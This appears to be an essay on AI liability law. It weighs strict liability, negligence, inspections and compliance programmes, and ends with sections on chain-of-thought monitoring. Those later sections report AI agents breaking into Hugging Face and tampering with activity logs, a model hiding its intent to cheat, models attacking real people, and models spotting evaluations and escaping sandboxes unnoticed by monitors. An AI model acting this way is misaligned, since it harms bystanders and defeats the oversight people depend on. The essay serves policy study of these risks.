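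Researchers would also struggle to repeat the study for AI. A plant in Ohio is subject to Ohio's law, but a developer usually sells the same model in every state, so it would set its safety spending in response to all the state laws at once.

### Handing the risk to someone who can't pay

In 1973 Allied Chemical, a large American manufacturer, subcontracted its production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company owned and run by two former Allied employees. Kepone dust covered the floor of the plant, and both companies were illegally discharging the chemical into the James River. Regulators fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, which it never paid because the whole company was worth $32 by then.

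Alberini and Austin tell this story to illustrate a weakness of strict liability, which is that a rich company may save money by giving its most dangerous work to a judgment-proof one. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for signs of this in data on small firms entering industries across the US economy between 1967 and 1980. They were interested in dangers such as workplace carcinogens, which cause disease so long after exposure that a small company has plenty of time to close first.

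The rules on liability for such diseases changed in the early 1970s. Ringleb and Wiggins linked this to substantial changes in how quickly small corporations entered risky sectors, and thought that large companies' shedding of hazardous work might be a significant problem. Alberini and Austin describe the finding more bluntly, saying that many small firms moved into the industries with the highest potential liability. The evidence is limited because entry figures don't show why a small firm entered a risky industry. A large company might have wanted to avoid lawsuits, or demand might have been growing.

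In the spill data for states with strict liability, a 1 percent rise in the number of small manufacturing plants went with a 1.24 percent rise in injuries, and the number of larger plants made no difference. In negligence states, injuries rose with the number of larger plants. Alberini and Austin took this as support for the idea that strict liability had pushed risky work towards small firms. It could also mean that large plants became more careful while small ones, with less to lose, did not. A later abstract of *Accidents Waiting to Happen* suggests more cautiously that small firms may have specialised in riskier processes, although their number had not necessarily grown. The study measured a plant's size by its number of employees because there were no state figures on companies' assets.

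Oil companies, by contrast, contracted out less work after the Exxon Valdez tanker spill increased their potential liability, according to *Liability and organizational choice* (2002). The paper's explanation is that a contractor that can't pay damages takes too little care, and its accidents may cost the company that hired it more than the arrangement saves. This explanation holds only if the hiring company still has to pay for some of those accidents.

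The best evidence that this matters comes from Akey and Appel, in *The Limits of Limited Liability*. In United States v. Bestfoods (1998), the Supreme Court gave some parent companies more protection from their subsidiaries' clean-up costs. Appeals courts in parts of the country had been readier to make parents pay, so the ruling changed the law only there. Akey and Appel compared those places with the rest and estimated that stronger protection raised subsidiaries' toxic emissions by 5 to 9 percent. Emissions rose because subsidiaries invested less in pollution control, not because they produced more, and Akey and Appel found that the effect came mainly from the less solvent ones. In *Discussion*, a response to the study, Sussman (2019) puts the fall in pollution control within the production process at 15 to 17 percent.

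This study comes closer than the others to measuring safety effort itself. Its findings may not apply to AI, because it concerns pollution that a plant releases every year, and companies may think differently about a disaster that will probably never happen.

AI developers have fewer ways to hand over their risks than chemical companies did. Training a leading model costs far too much for a company worth $32. A developer that tests a model on its own computers also has nobody to pass that risk to. After release, it could license the purchasing agent to a small firm that sells it to manufacturers, and a law that held only the deployer liable would encourage this. Or it could put its riskiest products in a subsidiary with few assets. Akey and Appel's results are a good reason to write any AI liability law so that it reaches the parent company.

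### When liability helps or hurts innovation

Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, found that the effect of liability on innovation depends on how much liability there is. They compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s, using data on liability insurance costs. Up to a moderate level, companies with higher liability costs did more research and brought out more new products. For the average company in the sample, liability raised research spending relative to the company's size by about 15 percent. At very high levels, the effect was negative, which is consistent with the argument, often made by opponents of strict liability, that it deters companies from developing useful products.

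These figures compare different companies at about the same time, so cause and effect may be mixed up. A company that invents many new products may pay more for insurance because its products are new.

The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo have studied what happened to medical technology when liability changed, beginning with American states that limited malpractice damages against doctors. Crotti (2016), in *Does Tort Reform Actually Stifle Medtech Innovation?*, reports that medical device patents fell by 14 percent in those states, especially in fields such as surgery where patients often sue. The likely reason is that doctors who fear being sued will pay more for devices that prevent injuries. Deployers of AI could create similar demand for safety. If a hospital is liable for what its AI does, it has good reason to buy the safest model, and developers would then compete to supply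 one.

Their next study found that liability can also badly damage innovation. Vitek, whose jaw implants turned out to be faulty, went bankrupt in 1990. Patients who had received the implants sued DuPont instead, because it had supplied the polymer and had plenty of money. Silicone suppliers faced similar suits over breast implants. Companies that made materials for many kinds of products began refusing to sell to implant makers, because those sales earned them little and could now lead to very expensive lawsuits.

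Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, measured the effect of liability risk on innovation using American device patents from 1985 to 1995. They excluded jaw and breast implants, which had caused the lawsuits. After 1990, patents for other implants fell by 36 percent relative to patents for other medical devices. American implant makers were affected more than foreign ones, which could more easily buy from foreign suppliers. DuPont's own polymer patents showed no decline.

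Congress exempted the suppliers from most of this liability in 1998, and implant patents recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that losing these devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year. That figure leaves out any benefit from fewer faulty implants, so it can't show whether patients were worse off overall.

Galasso and Luo say the same thing could happen in AI, and the comparison is a good one. A foundation model, like a polymer, goes into thousands of other companies' products, and many of those companies are start-ups that would go bankrupt if sued. A developer that feared suits over medical errors could stop selling to medical start-ups if they brought in only a little of its revenue. Some of the start-ups would probably switch to a downloadable model from a foreign developer, which would be harder for an injured patient to sue. This supports Ramakrishnan's worry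 about losing the wider benefits of AI, particularly if the law makes the developer pay for mistakes that are really the fault of a deployer with no money.

The evidence is more reassuring for suits against the maker of the product itself. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. According to Galasso and Luo's shorter account, 16 of these companies faced 37 mass lawsuits, made up of more than 215,000 individual cases. During a lawsuit, which lasted about seven years on average, the company introduced new products of the type in dispute about 40 percent less often. Competitors making the same type of product also slowed down, though by less. Other product lines were unaffected, patenting continued, and the new products returned once the case ended. Devices introduced after a lawsuit had fewer and less serious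 reported problems than earlier ones.

One reason for the delay is that lawyers advise companies to be careful about redesigning a product during a case, because a new design can look like an admission that the old one was defective. An AI developer could hardly wait seven years to change its model. By the end of such a case, the model that did the harm would probably be long out of use, and what the company learned about that model's faults might not apply to the current one. The study also covers only large companies and the biggest lawsuits, so it provides little evidence about start-ups that one case could destroy.

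All of this research measures how much liability companies faced, or whether they had been sued. It doesn't compare strict liability with negligence, since American product liability mixes the two. The results can't settle the argument between Weil and Ramakrishnan, but they suggest that the amount of liability and who bears it matter at least as much as whether the victim has to prove carelessness.

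### Reporting faults to a regulator

The device study also includes some evidence on whether reporting a fault leads to lawsuits. The US Food and Drug Administration collects reports of injuries and malfunctions from manufacturers and hospitals, and normally puts them in a public database. Between 1999 and 2019 it ran a separate system for 100 types of device and never published those reports. Galasso and Luo found that whether the reports were public significantly affected the likelihood of litigation.

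This fits the theory that companies avoid looking for faults because the results can be used against them. The study examined lawsuits, not whether companies searched less hard, so it isn't direct proof. But it suggests that AI reporting laws involve a trade-off between informing victims and encouraging developers to report.

A promise of confidentiality would be harder to keep in AI. With 45 device companies and many types of product, a single report seldom reveals which company it is about. So few companies build the most advanced AI models that a report might be easy to trace even with the name removed.

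The same study offers some support for replacing lawsuits with approval before release. In Riegel v. Medtronic (2008), the Supreme Court ruled that federal law bars many state-law claims over devices that have passed the regulator's strictest review. Lawsuits over those devices then fell, as did the associated delays to new products. AI developers might want the same protection, but the device makers had already satisfied a regulator that could keep their products off the market. No American AI law now in force requires that kind of approval.

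### Random inspections

A standing duty is only useful if somebody checks that companies are meeting it. The effect of inspections is hard to measure because inspectors tend to go where there has been trouble. Inspected workplaces can look more dangerous than the rest even if the inspections made them safer. Ordinary statistical comparisons can be highly inaccurate for this kind of reason, according to the *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014), a description of research on American workplace safety.

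California's safety regulator chooses some of the workplaces it inspects at random, which largely removes the bias from comparing inspected workplaces with uninspected ones. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar, eligible workplaces that were not picked. Levine (2012) testified to Congress that the inspected workplaces had 9 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower costs for compensating injured workers. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment, wages or sales, or put companies out of business.

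This is the strongest study of any of the rules, because inspections were assigned at random. But it covers only one state, and it doesn't separate the effect of possible fines from the effect of an inspector pointing out a hazard the manager had missed. It also doesn't test the safety rules themselves, since both groups had to obey them.

One clear advantage of inspections for AI is that an inspector can look at the model, the test environment and the logs before anything goes wrong. A model can do harm while its developer is still testing it, as OpenAI's agents did, and nobody outside the company can sue over a risk they don't know about. Because there are so few leading developers, a regulator could also visit all of them regularly, or even keep staff there permanently.

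Other features of AI development make the California result harder to apply. Factory inspectors can look for known hazards, such as an unguarded saw, but AI inspectors have no settled list of hazards, and a list written this year could be out of date by next year. AI inspectors would also need to understand the technology about as well as the developer's staff.

It would also be hard to tell whether AI inspections were working. If a regulator inspects every developer, there is no uninspected group for comparison, and catastrophes are too rare for anyone to detect a 9 percent fall in them. Researchers could instead measure smaller things, such as how often agents get out of their test environments or how long staff take to respond to an alarm. Those measurements would be useful only if they were related to the risk of catastrophe, and Weil's near-miss damages have the same problem.

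### Are compliance programmes cosmetic?

The law professor Kimberly Krawiec has long argued that companies adopt compliance programmes mainly to reduce their liability. Krawiec's *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* found little evidence that the programmes prevent wrongdoing. *Organizational Misconduct*, Krawiec's more detailed 2005 review of the research, identified only three large studies of programmes like those that the American sentencing guidelines reward, and none found that the programmes deterred lawbreaking.

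One of the three, by M. Cash Mathews, examined the actions that four federal agencies took against 485 corporations between 1973 and 1980. It found little connection between having a code of conduct and obeying the law. Companies whose codes stressed the firm's reputation, or made employees sign statements of compliance, had more violations. Another, by McKendall and colleagues, found that companies with the recommended programmes had no fewer workplace safety violations, and had more wilful and repeated ones. The researchers thought that senior managers were likely to know about wilful violations, so the programmes might be there to protect those managers.

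These findings are worrying, but they don't prove that the programmes were useless. Good programmes could look bad for two reasons. A company that monitors its staff properly will uncover offences that a careless company never notices, and some of those will end up in the official figures. Companies may also set up a programme because they have just been caught, much as states with many spills adopted strict liability. Mathews's study also tested older and probably weaker programmes, because its data end more than a decade before the sentencing guidelines for companies came into force in 1991.

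The evidence for compliance programmes also has problems. Some studies of ethics codes found that they improved behaviour, but several of these asked people whether they thought a code was important, or how they would act in an imaginary situation. In one of the more sceptical studies, employees said they had never consulted their company's code.

More importantly, Krawiec argues that courts can't easily tell a good programme from a bad one. Lauren Edelman and colleagues studied 116 American court decisions about employers' grievance procedures, and 91 percent of the decisions indicated that a well-designed procedure would protect the employer from liability. If judges give a company credit for having a procedure, it can buy the cheapest one that will satisfy them. Krawiec would therefore keep strict liability and reduce the penalty only when a company shows that its monitoring revealed something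 useful and that it acted on the information.

Some kinds of programme seem to work better than others. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly studied more than 800 American employers from 1971 to 1999 to see which measures increased the number of women and black people in management. Diversity training generally did not. Making particular staff or a committee responsible for the results worked better, and such measures tended to have more effect at companies with government contracts, which had their own legal obligations. Hiring and promotion differ from AI safety, but the study suggests that a court should give more weight to a safety officer who can stop a release than to a training course that everyone has taken.

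A company's own incentives can also defeat a programme. When sales were falling at the car repair centres of the American retailer Sears, managers set sales quotas and paid mechanics by commission. Employees began selling customers unnecessary parts and repairs, and Sears paid $60 million to settle the resulting suits. An AI developer that rewards its staff for releasing models quickly could undermine a good testing policy in the same way.

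Krawiec's criticism probably applies more strongly to AI than to most businesses, because the methods change so fast. A test that was excellent last year may miss the faults of the newest models, and a judge who can't evaluate the test will be tempted to count the documents instead. The small number of developers helps somewhat, because expert evaluators could get to know each company's programme well, which they couldn't do for the thousands of firms the sentencing guidelines cover. A court could also more easily apply Krawiec's own standard, which is whether the company found something and acted on it. OpenAI would have done badly by that standard in the Hugging Face case, because it resumed testing despite earlier warnings.

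## Which kinds of alignment work does each rule reward?

Safety spending covers different activities, and a rule that encourages one may do little for another. The purchasing agent's developer could do five kinds of alignment work: train the agent to be less inclined to deceive suppliers, monitor it in use and stop suspicious messages, correct the fault after a forgery, pay for basic research into why models deceive people, or delay the agent's release or never release it.

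The table gives a judgement of how strongly each rule encourages each kind of work. It assumes that the developer can pay its damages, and that liability for an output covers any harm that victims can trace to that output.

| Alignment work | Liability for the output | Liability for failure to prevent | Standing duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better training | Strong, even for untried methods | Strong for established methods only | Weak: a regulator can test a model but can't easily prescribe its training |
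| Monitoring in use | Mixed: it prevents harm but helps victims trace the rest | Strong where monitoring is normal practice | Strong |
| Correction after incidents | Strong for faults that are likely to recur | Very strong after a warning | Moderate: the law often requires reports, not repairs |
| Basic research | Weak | Very weak | Possible through compulsory funding |
| Delaying or withholding a model | Strong | Strong only if release would be unreasonable | Strong if a regulator can block release |

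### Known methods and new ones

Weil argues that negligence law requires developers to take only well-established precautions. Suppose an established test costs $1 million and prevents $3 million of expected harm, while an untried training method costs $2 million and would prevent another $6 million. A developer facing negligence liability has a legal reason to pay only for the test, but a strictly liable developer would pay for both.

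Negligence is therefore better at spreading good methods than at producing new ones. Judges can improve on this somewhat by refusing to accept an industry's habits as the standard. Kierans and colleagues cite an American case from 1932, in which a tugboat's owner fell short of reasonable care by not providing a working radio receiver, even though tugs commonly went without one. *Operational Agency* (2026) applies the same principle to AI, arguing that a developer with safety logs and risk assessments has a duty to act on them, whatever the rest of the industry does. But radios were already on sale in 1932, and if they hadn't been, the court could hardly have blamed the owner for not inventing one.

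The law on professional negligence gives established practice even more weight. As *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) explains, English law does not treat professionals as negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of professional opinion accepts as proper and that stands up to "logical scrutiny". An AI developer might rely on a future standard from NIST, for example. But many of the experts who make up professional opinion on advanced AI work for the few companies that would be defendants. If those companies all settled for modest precautions, courts could find them negligent only if the precautions failed logical scrutiny.

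Some American scholars think AI development should be more like a profession. Bryan Choi has explored judging AI developers by the customary practice of their field, as courts often judge doctors. That approach allows a range of methods, which suits a subject on which experts disagree. Chinmayi Sharma would require AI engineers to hold licences, and would have the profession set technical standards and police its members. Licensing could help when a company is rushing a release, because an engineer who might lose a licence has a personal reason to refuse to approve it. It would do less to encourage invention, because engineers would be safe if they followed the standard and would have to justify departing from it.

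A fixed checklist would make this problem worse. Yao proposes a "Reasonable Agent Standard" that would require four features in an agent's design, including gates that verify constraints. Such a gate might have stopped the agent that committed its user to paying 24,000 Swiss francs for a sponsorship in Davos. A judge can check whether a feature exists without being an expert in machine learning. But developers might build the four features and stop there, even after someone finds a better one. Yao leaves some room for judgement by asking for controls in proportion to the risk.

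AI methods change quickly enough for this to matter. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body that tests advanced models, concluded in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk. It wants to work with the industry on best practice that could later inform formal standards, and it isn't asking for compulsory rules. That seems the right order for methods this new. A legislature that didn't want to wait could write a goal into law, such as catching forged documents before they go out, and let a technical body revise the methods every year.

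A demanding standard can also discourage developers from doing the work it covers. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that large developers might avoid building agents for a particular field if those agents were held to a higher standard than general-purpose agents working in the same field. The purchasing agent's developer could then sell a general-purpose agent and leave customers to adapt it, although customers would know much less than the developer about how to test it for forgery.

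### Research that rivals can use

Basic research is the hardest kind of work to reward through liability, because most of the benefit goes to other companies. Suppose a $30 million research project would discover a training method that ten similar developers could use. Each would spend $2 million to use it and prevent $10 million of harm. Society would gain $80 million from the method, so the project is well worth doing.

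If one of the ten developers pays for the project and publishes the result, under strict liability it saves only its own $8 million and so loses $22 million. It loses more under negligence, because a developer that already meets the standard of care saves nothing when its models do less harm. Once courts come to expect the new method, the company must also spend $2 million on using it, which brings its loss to $32 million.

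The result depends on the company's size. A developer with half the industry's business would save $40 million under strict liability, enough to justify the project on its own. A company could also try to sell what it discovers, but an explanation of why models deceive people is harder to sell than a testing tool. Negligence does reward one kind of research, the kind that makes the existing standard cheaper to meet. If careful testing costs $5 million per model, a developer has good reason to look for a way to do it for $1 million.

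The EU's state-of-the-art defence could discourage laboratories from publishing ways to detect hidden faults. Publishing such a method may remove the defence for every company still running a model with the fault it detects, including the laboratory itself.

Insurance might solve part of the problem. A mutual insurer covering all ten developers would save the full $80 million under strict liability, so it would gain by funding the project. A standing duty could have a similar effect if it required each developer to contribute $3 million to a common research fund. A regulator can count the money more easily than it can judge the research, which is the main weakness of such a levy. Companies allowed to spend the money themselves would be tempted to relabel ordinary product work as safety research, so independent scientists would have to choose the projects.

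### Curing the symptom

A strictly liable developer has a clear reason to correct a fault, because it will pay every time the agent repeats it. Under negligence, the first forgery makes the second one foreseeable, and a developer that does nothing may also owe punitive damages. Standing duties give a less direct reason to correct the fault. California's SB 53, for example, sets a deadline for reporting a critical incident, but reporting the incident doesn't correct the fault behind it.

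But as Weil conceded about near misses, a developer can prevent the visible failure without fixing its cause. After more training, the purchasing agent might stop forging payment confirmations and start falsely telling suppliers by phone that the money is on its way.

Suppose a quick correction costs $1 million and removes nearly all the forgeries. A deeper one costs $20 million, removes the same forgeries, and also eliminates a 0.1 percent chance that the agent's dishonesty will contribute to a $100 billion catastrophe. The extra work is worth $100 million to society and costs $19 million. But a developer with $5 billion in assets could lose at most that much in the catastrophe, so under strict liability the extra work is worth only $5 million to it, and it would choose the quick correction. A developer would need more than $19 billion in assets to choose the deeper one. Under negligence,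 even a rich company might choose the quick correction if a court would accept it as reasonable.

Some experimental evidence supports this worry. In 2025 Bowen Baker and other researchers at OpenAI penalised a model during training when its written reasoning showed that it intended to cheat on programming tasks. With enough of this pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing the intention in its reasoning. A company fined for every incriminating line in its logs might end up with a model that hides its intentions in the same way.

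A model's stated views about harm don't reliably predict what it does. During a UK AISI test of hacking ability in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (one that reaches its targets through software they rely on) on real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. Teaching such a model to give better answers about harm would not necessarily make it safer.

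A standing duty to pass a test has the same weakness. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that models now more often tell tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. If the law requires an agent to pass a deception test, the developer has a reason to train it until it passes, which may make it honest only during tests. The table therefore rates standing duties as weak for training, although a regulator could reduce this weakness by changing the tests often and keeping them secret.

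Suppressing a harmful behavior is useful even if the disposition behind it remains. The supplier doesn't care why the agent has stopped forging documents, and a quick correction will be enough for many everyday harms. The case for deeper work depends on the possibility that the same disposition will cause much worse harm later, which is also the kind a liability rule is least able to price.

### Inside the model or outside it

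Some safeguards are part of the model, while others depend on the people and software around it. An ideal rule would let the developer choose among them and reward each only according to how much harm it prevents. Ramakrishnan argues that vicarious liability does not do this because it makes the developer liable for the model's own "negligence".

In one of his examples, a user asks whether a poisonous mushroom is edible, and the model says yes. If the model made the answer up, a court could call it negligent, as it would a professional who invented facts for a client. But if the model found the answer in a database that the developer connected to it, the court would have to decide whether trusting the database was reasonable. If it was, the model did nothing wrong and the developer escapes vicarious liability, even though the developer chose a bad database.

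The same rule can distort a developer's choice of safeguards. Suppose a model can help with dangerous biology. The developer could train it to refuse suspicious requests, or verify users' identities and give only approved scientists access to the dangerous material. Suppose also that the two safeguards cost the same and each lets through one criminal in a hundred. If a criminal fools a well-trained model, the developer can argue that the model was as careful as a reasonable person would have been. If a criminal passes the identity check with stolen documents, the model may answer the question, and its answer looks careless. The developer therefore has a legal reason to prefer the training, even if honest scientists would get fewer refusals with the identity check.

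Ordinary strict liability has no such bias, because the developer would pay for the harm in both cases. Negligence has little bias, since the court would ask whether the developer's precautions as a whole were reasonable.

Product liability tends to favour safeguards in the product's design. When an automated system flags suspicious use and employees review the flags, the right amount of human review depends on how good the flagging is. Ramakrishnan points out that a negligence court can consider the flagging and the review together. Under California's standard instruction on defective design, however, jurors consider the risks, benefits and alternatives of a design, and a lapse by human reviewers isn't a design. He quotes Choi's objection that product law risks "minimizing the human processes behind the development" of an AI system. Law professor Catherine Sharkey replies that a claimant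 can use choices about data and testing as evidence in a product case. Ramakrishnan accepts this but thinks the emphasis on design will still distract juries.

The bias is limited, because a reviewer who stops a forgery saves the developer money under any rule that would have made it pay for the forgery. The legal test affects only liability for harm that gets past the safeguards. For monitoring, the larger drawback of strict liability is still that victims can use the logs as evidence.

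### Keeping a model back

Strict liability encourages a developer to delay any model whose expected harm exceeds its expected profit, while negligence does so only if a court would consider the release itself unreasonable. A developer is less likely to delay when a rival is about to release something similar, because it would lose customers and the public might be no safer. A regulator with the power to block releases can delay every company's release at once, which addresses this problem better than either form of liability.

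The legal rule also affects where a developer uses its dangerous models. Product liability applies only when a company sells or distributes something, so a developer can avoid it by using a dangerous model internally. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that uses an unreleased model to sell its other products on message boards. The model encourages a user's psychotic delusions about his brother, and the user attacks the brother, who has no product liability claim because the developer never distributed the model. Product liability also doesn't apply if the developer gives an early copy to a testing firm it hasn't properly checked and a criminal on the firm's staff misuses the model, but negligence covers both cases.

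This gap is becoming more important. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal testing, and UK AISI says that risks are now emerging earlier, during development. A rule that encourages companies to withhold models from customers is of limited use if their own staff still run thousands of copies.

### Monitoring is getting harder

Monitoring looks like the best use of a standing duty, but the duty's usefulness depends on how well the monitoring works. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell what it is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. The institute warns that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

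The most informative evidence is often the chain of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a task. Delaney, Guest and Araujo explain in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* that someone reading this text can intervene when it reveals a worrying intention. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that read the reasoning did better than those that saw only the model's actions, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) already thought in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that the opportunity to monitor models this way might be fragile.

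In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models were bad at controlling what their reasoning showed, which was still fairly good news. By November, OpenAI was less optimistic. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better initial training and some changes in architecture improve a model's ability to reason without writing anything down. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can make a model better at controlling what it does write. The paper concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

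On 2 December, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported the same trend in its tests of unreleased models. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the detailed figures. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems without writing out any steps, including problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving a topic out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

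In another experiment, researchers told models to escape from a simulated sandbox, a restricted environment meant to contain them, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15 percent for earlier models. The version tested had its safeguards turned off. Including the 64 percent of runs in which it refused to try, it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of runs.

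Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being watched. In 96 percent of runs in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when told about a monitor.

The institute thinks monitoring still works well when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning to carry out. OpenAI's agents have tried to tamper with records of their own activity, but their reasoning remained readable as they did so, and METR found no evidence that they had falsified that reasoning. However, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than they expected.

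### What can a duty to monitor demand?

Negligence law requires only reasonable precautions, so a developer that ran a good monitor was not careless if no available monitor could have caught the forgery. The duty therefore becomes lighter as models become harder to oversee, which is when the public most needs protection. Strict liability avoids this problem because the developer is liable even if it took reasonable precautions.

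One solution is to apply the duty earlier, to the decisions that make a model hard to monitor. Korbak and colleagues recommended in 2025 that developers consider how their choices affect monitorability, and a claimant could cite that advice against a company that ignored it. In *Suspicious Minds* (2026), O'Keefe and Winter take the firmer position that advances in AI systems' capabilities must not make those systems harder to scrutinise.

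This would be easier to enforce for some decisions than for others. A court or regulator could reasonably ask a company to justify choosing an architecture in which the model reasons entirely in its internal state, with no readable text. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary of a May 2026 report based partly on interviews with 25 experts, warns that such architectures would remove one of the strongest sources of oversight if they replaced today's models. The experts disagreed about whether that will happen. It would be much harder to call a company careless for making its model more intelligent through better initial training, even though OpenAI's research suggests that this also makes models harder to monitor.

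The law could also require developers to measure monitorability. The May report identified more than 20 ways oversight could get worse, and warned that some of the loss could go unnoticed because many of the relevant properties are not routinely tracked. A duty to measure them before each release would be enforceable even if the results were bad, and the measurements would show regulators and insurers how much to rely on a company's monitoring.

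Outsiders could then check whether the monitoring works. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) write that AI monitors, often built from a developer's own models, are now the main oversight of agents used inside AI companies. They propose that independent evaluators work inside the company and test specific claims, including that the monitors cover every internal use of the company's agents, would detect an agent running without authorisation, and can themselves be trusted. These tests are better than a checklist because a company can't pass them just by installing a monitor. The claim about detection will be the hardest to test, since evaluators have to imitate an agent that may be better at hiding than any they have seen.

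A duty to monitor must also avoid penalising the evidence that monitoring depends on, because OpenAI's model learned to hide its intention to cheat when it was penalised for revealing it. A regulator should fine a developer for ignoring a warning in the model's reasoning, but not simply because the warning appeared there.

Where monitoring is weak, the law can require tighter limits on what an agent can do. The purchasing agent, for example, doesn't need the power to issue payment confirmations, because the customer's bank could send them directly. For agents that need more freedom, developers can block suspicious actions or reverse them afterwards, though the experts UK AISI interviewed disagreed about whether combining such controls with monitoring of actions would be enough. The December tests give some support for combining monitoring with tighter limits. The monitor caught nearly all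 the escapes that required the most complex steps, so a regulator could make an imperfect monitor more effective by requiring a sandbox that is harder to escape.
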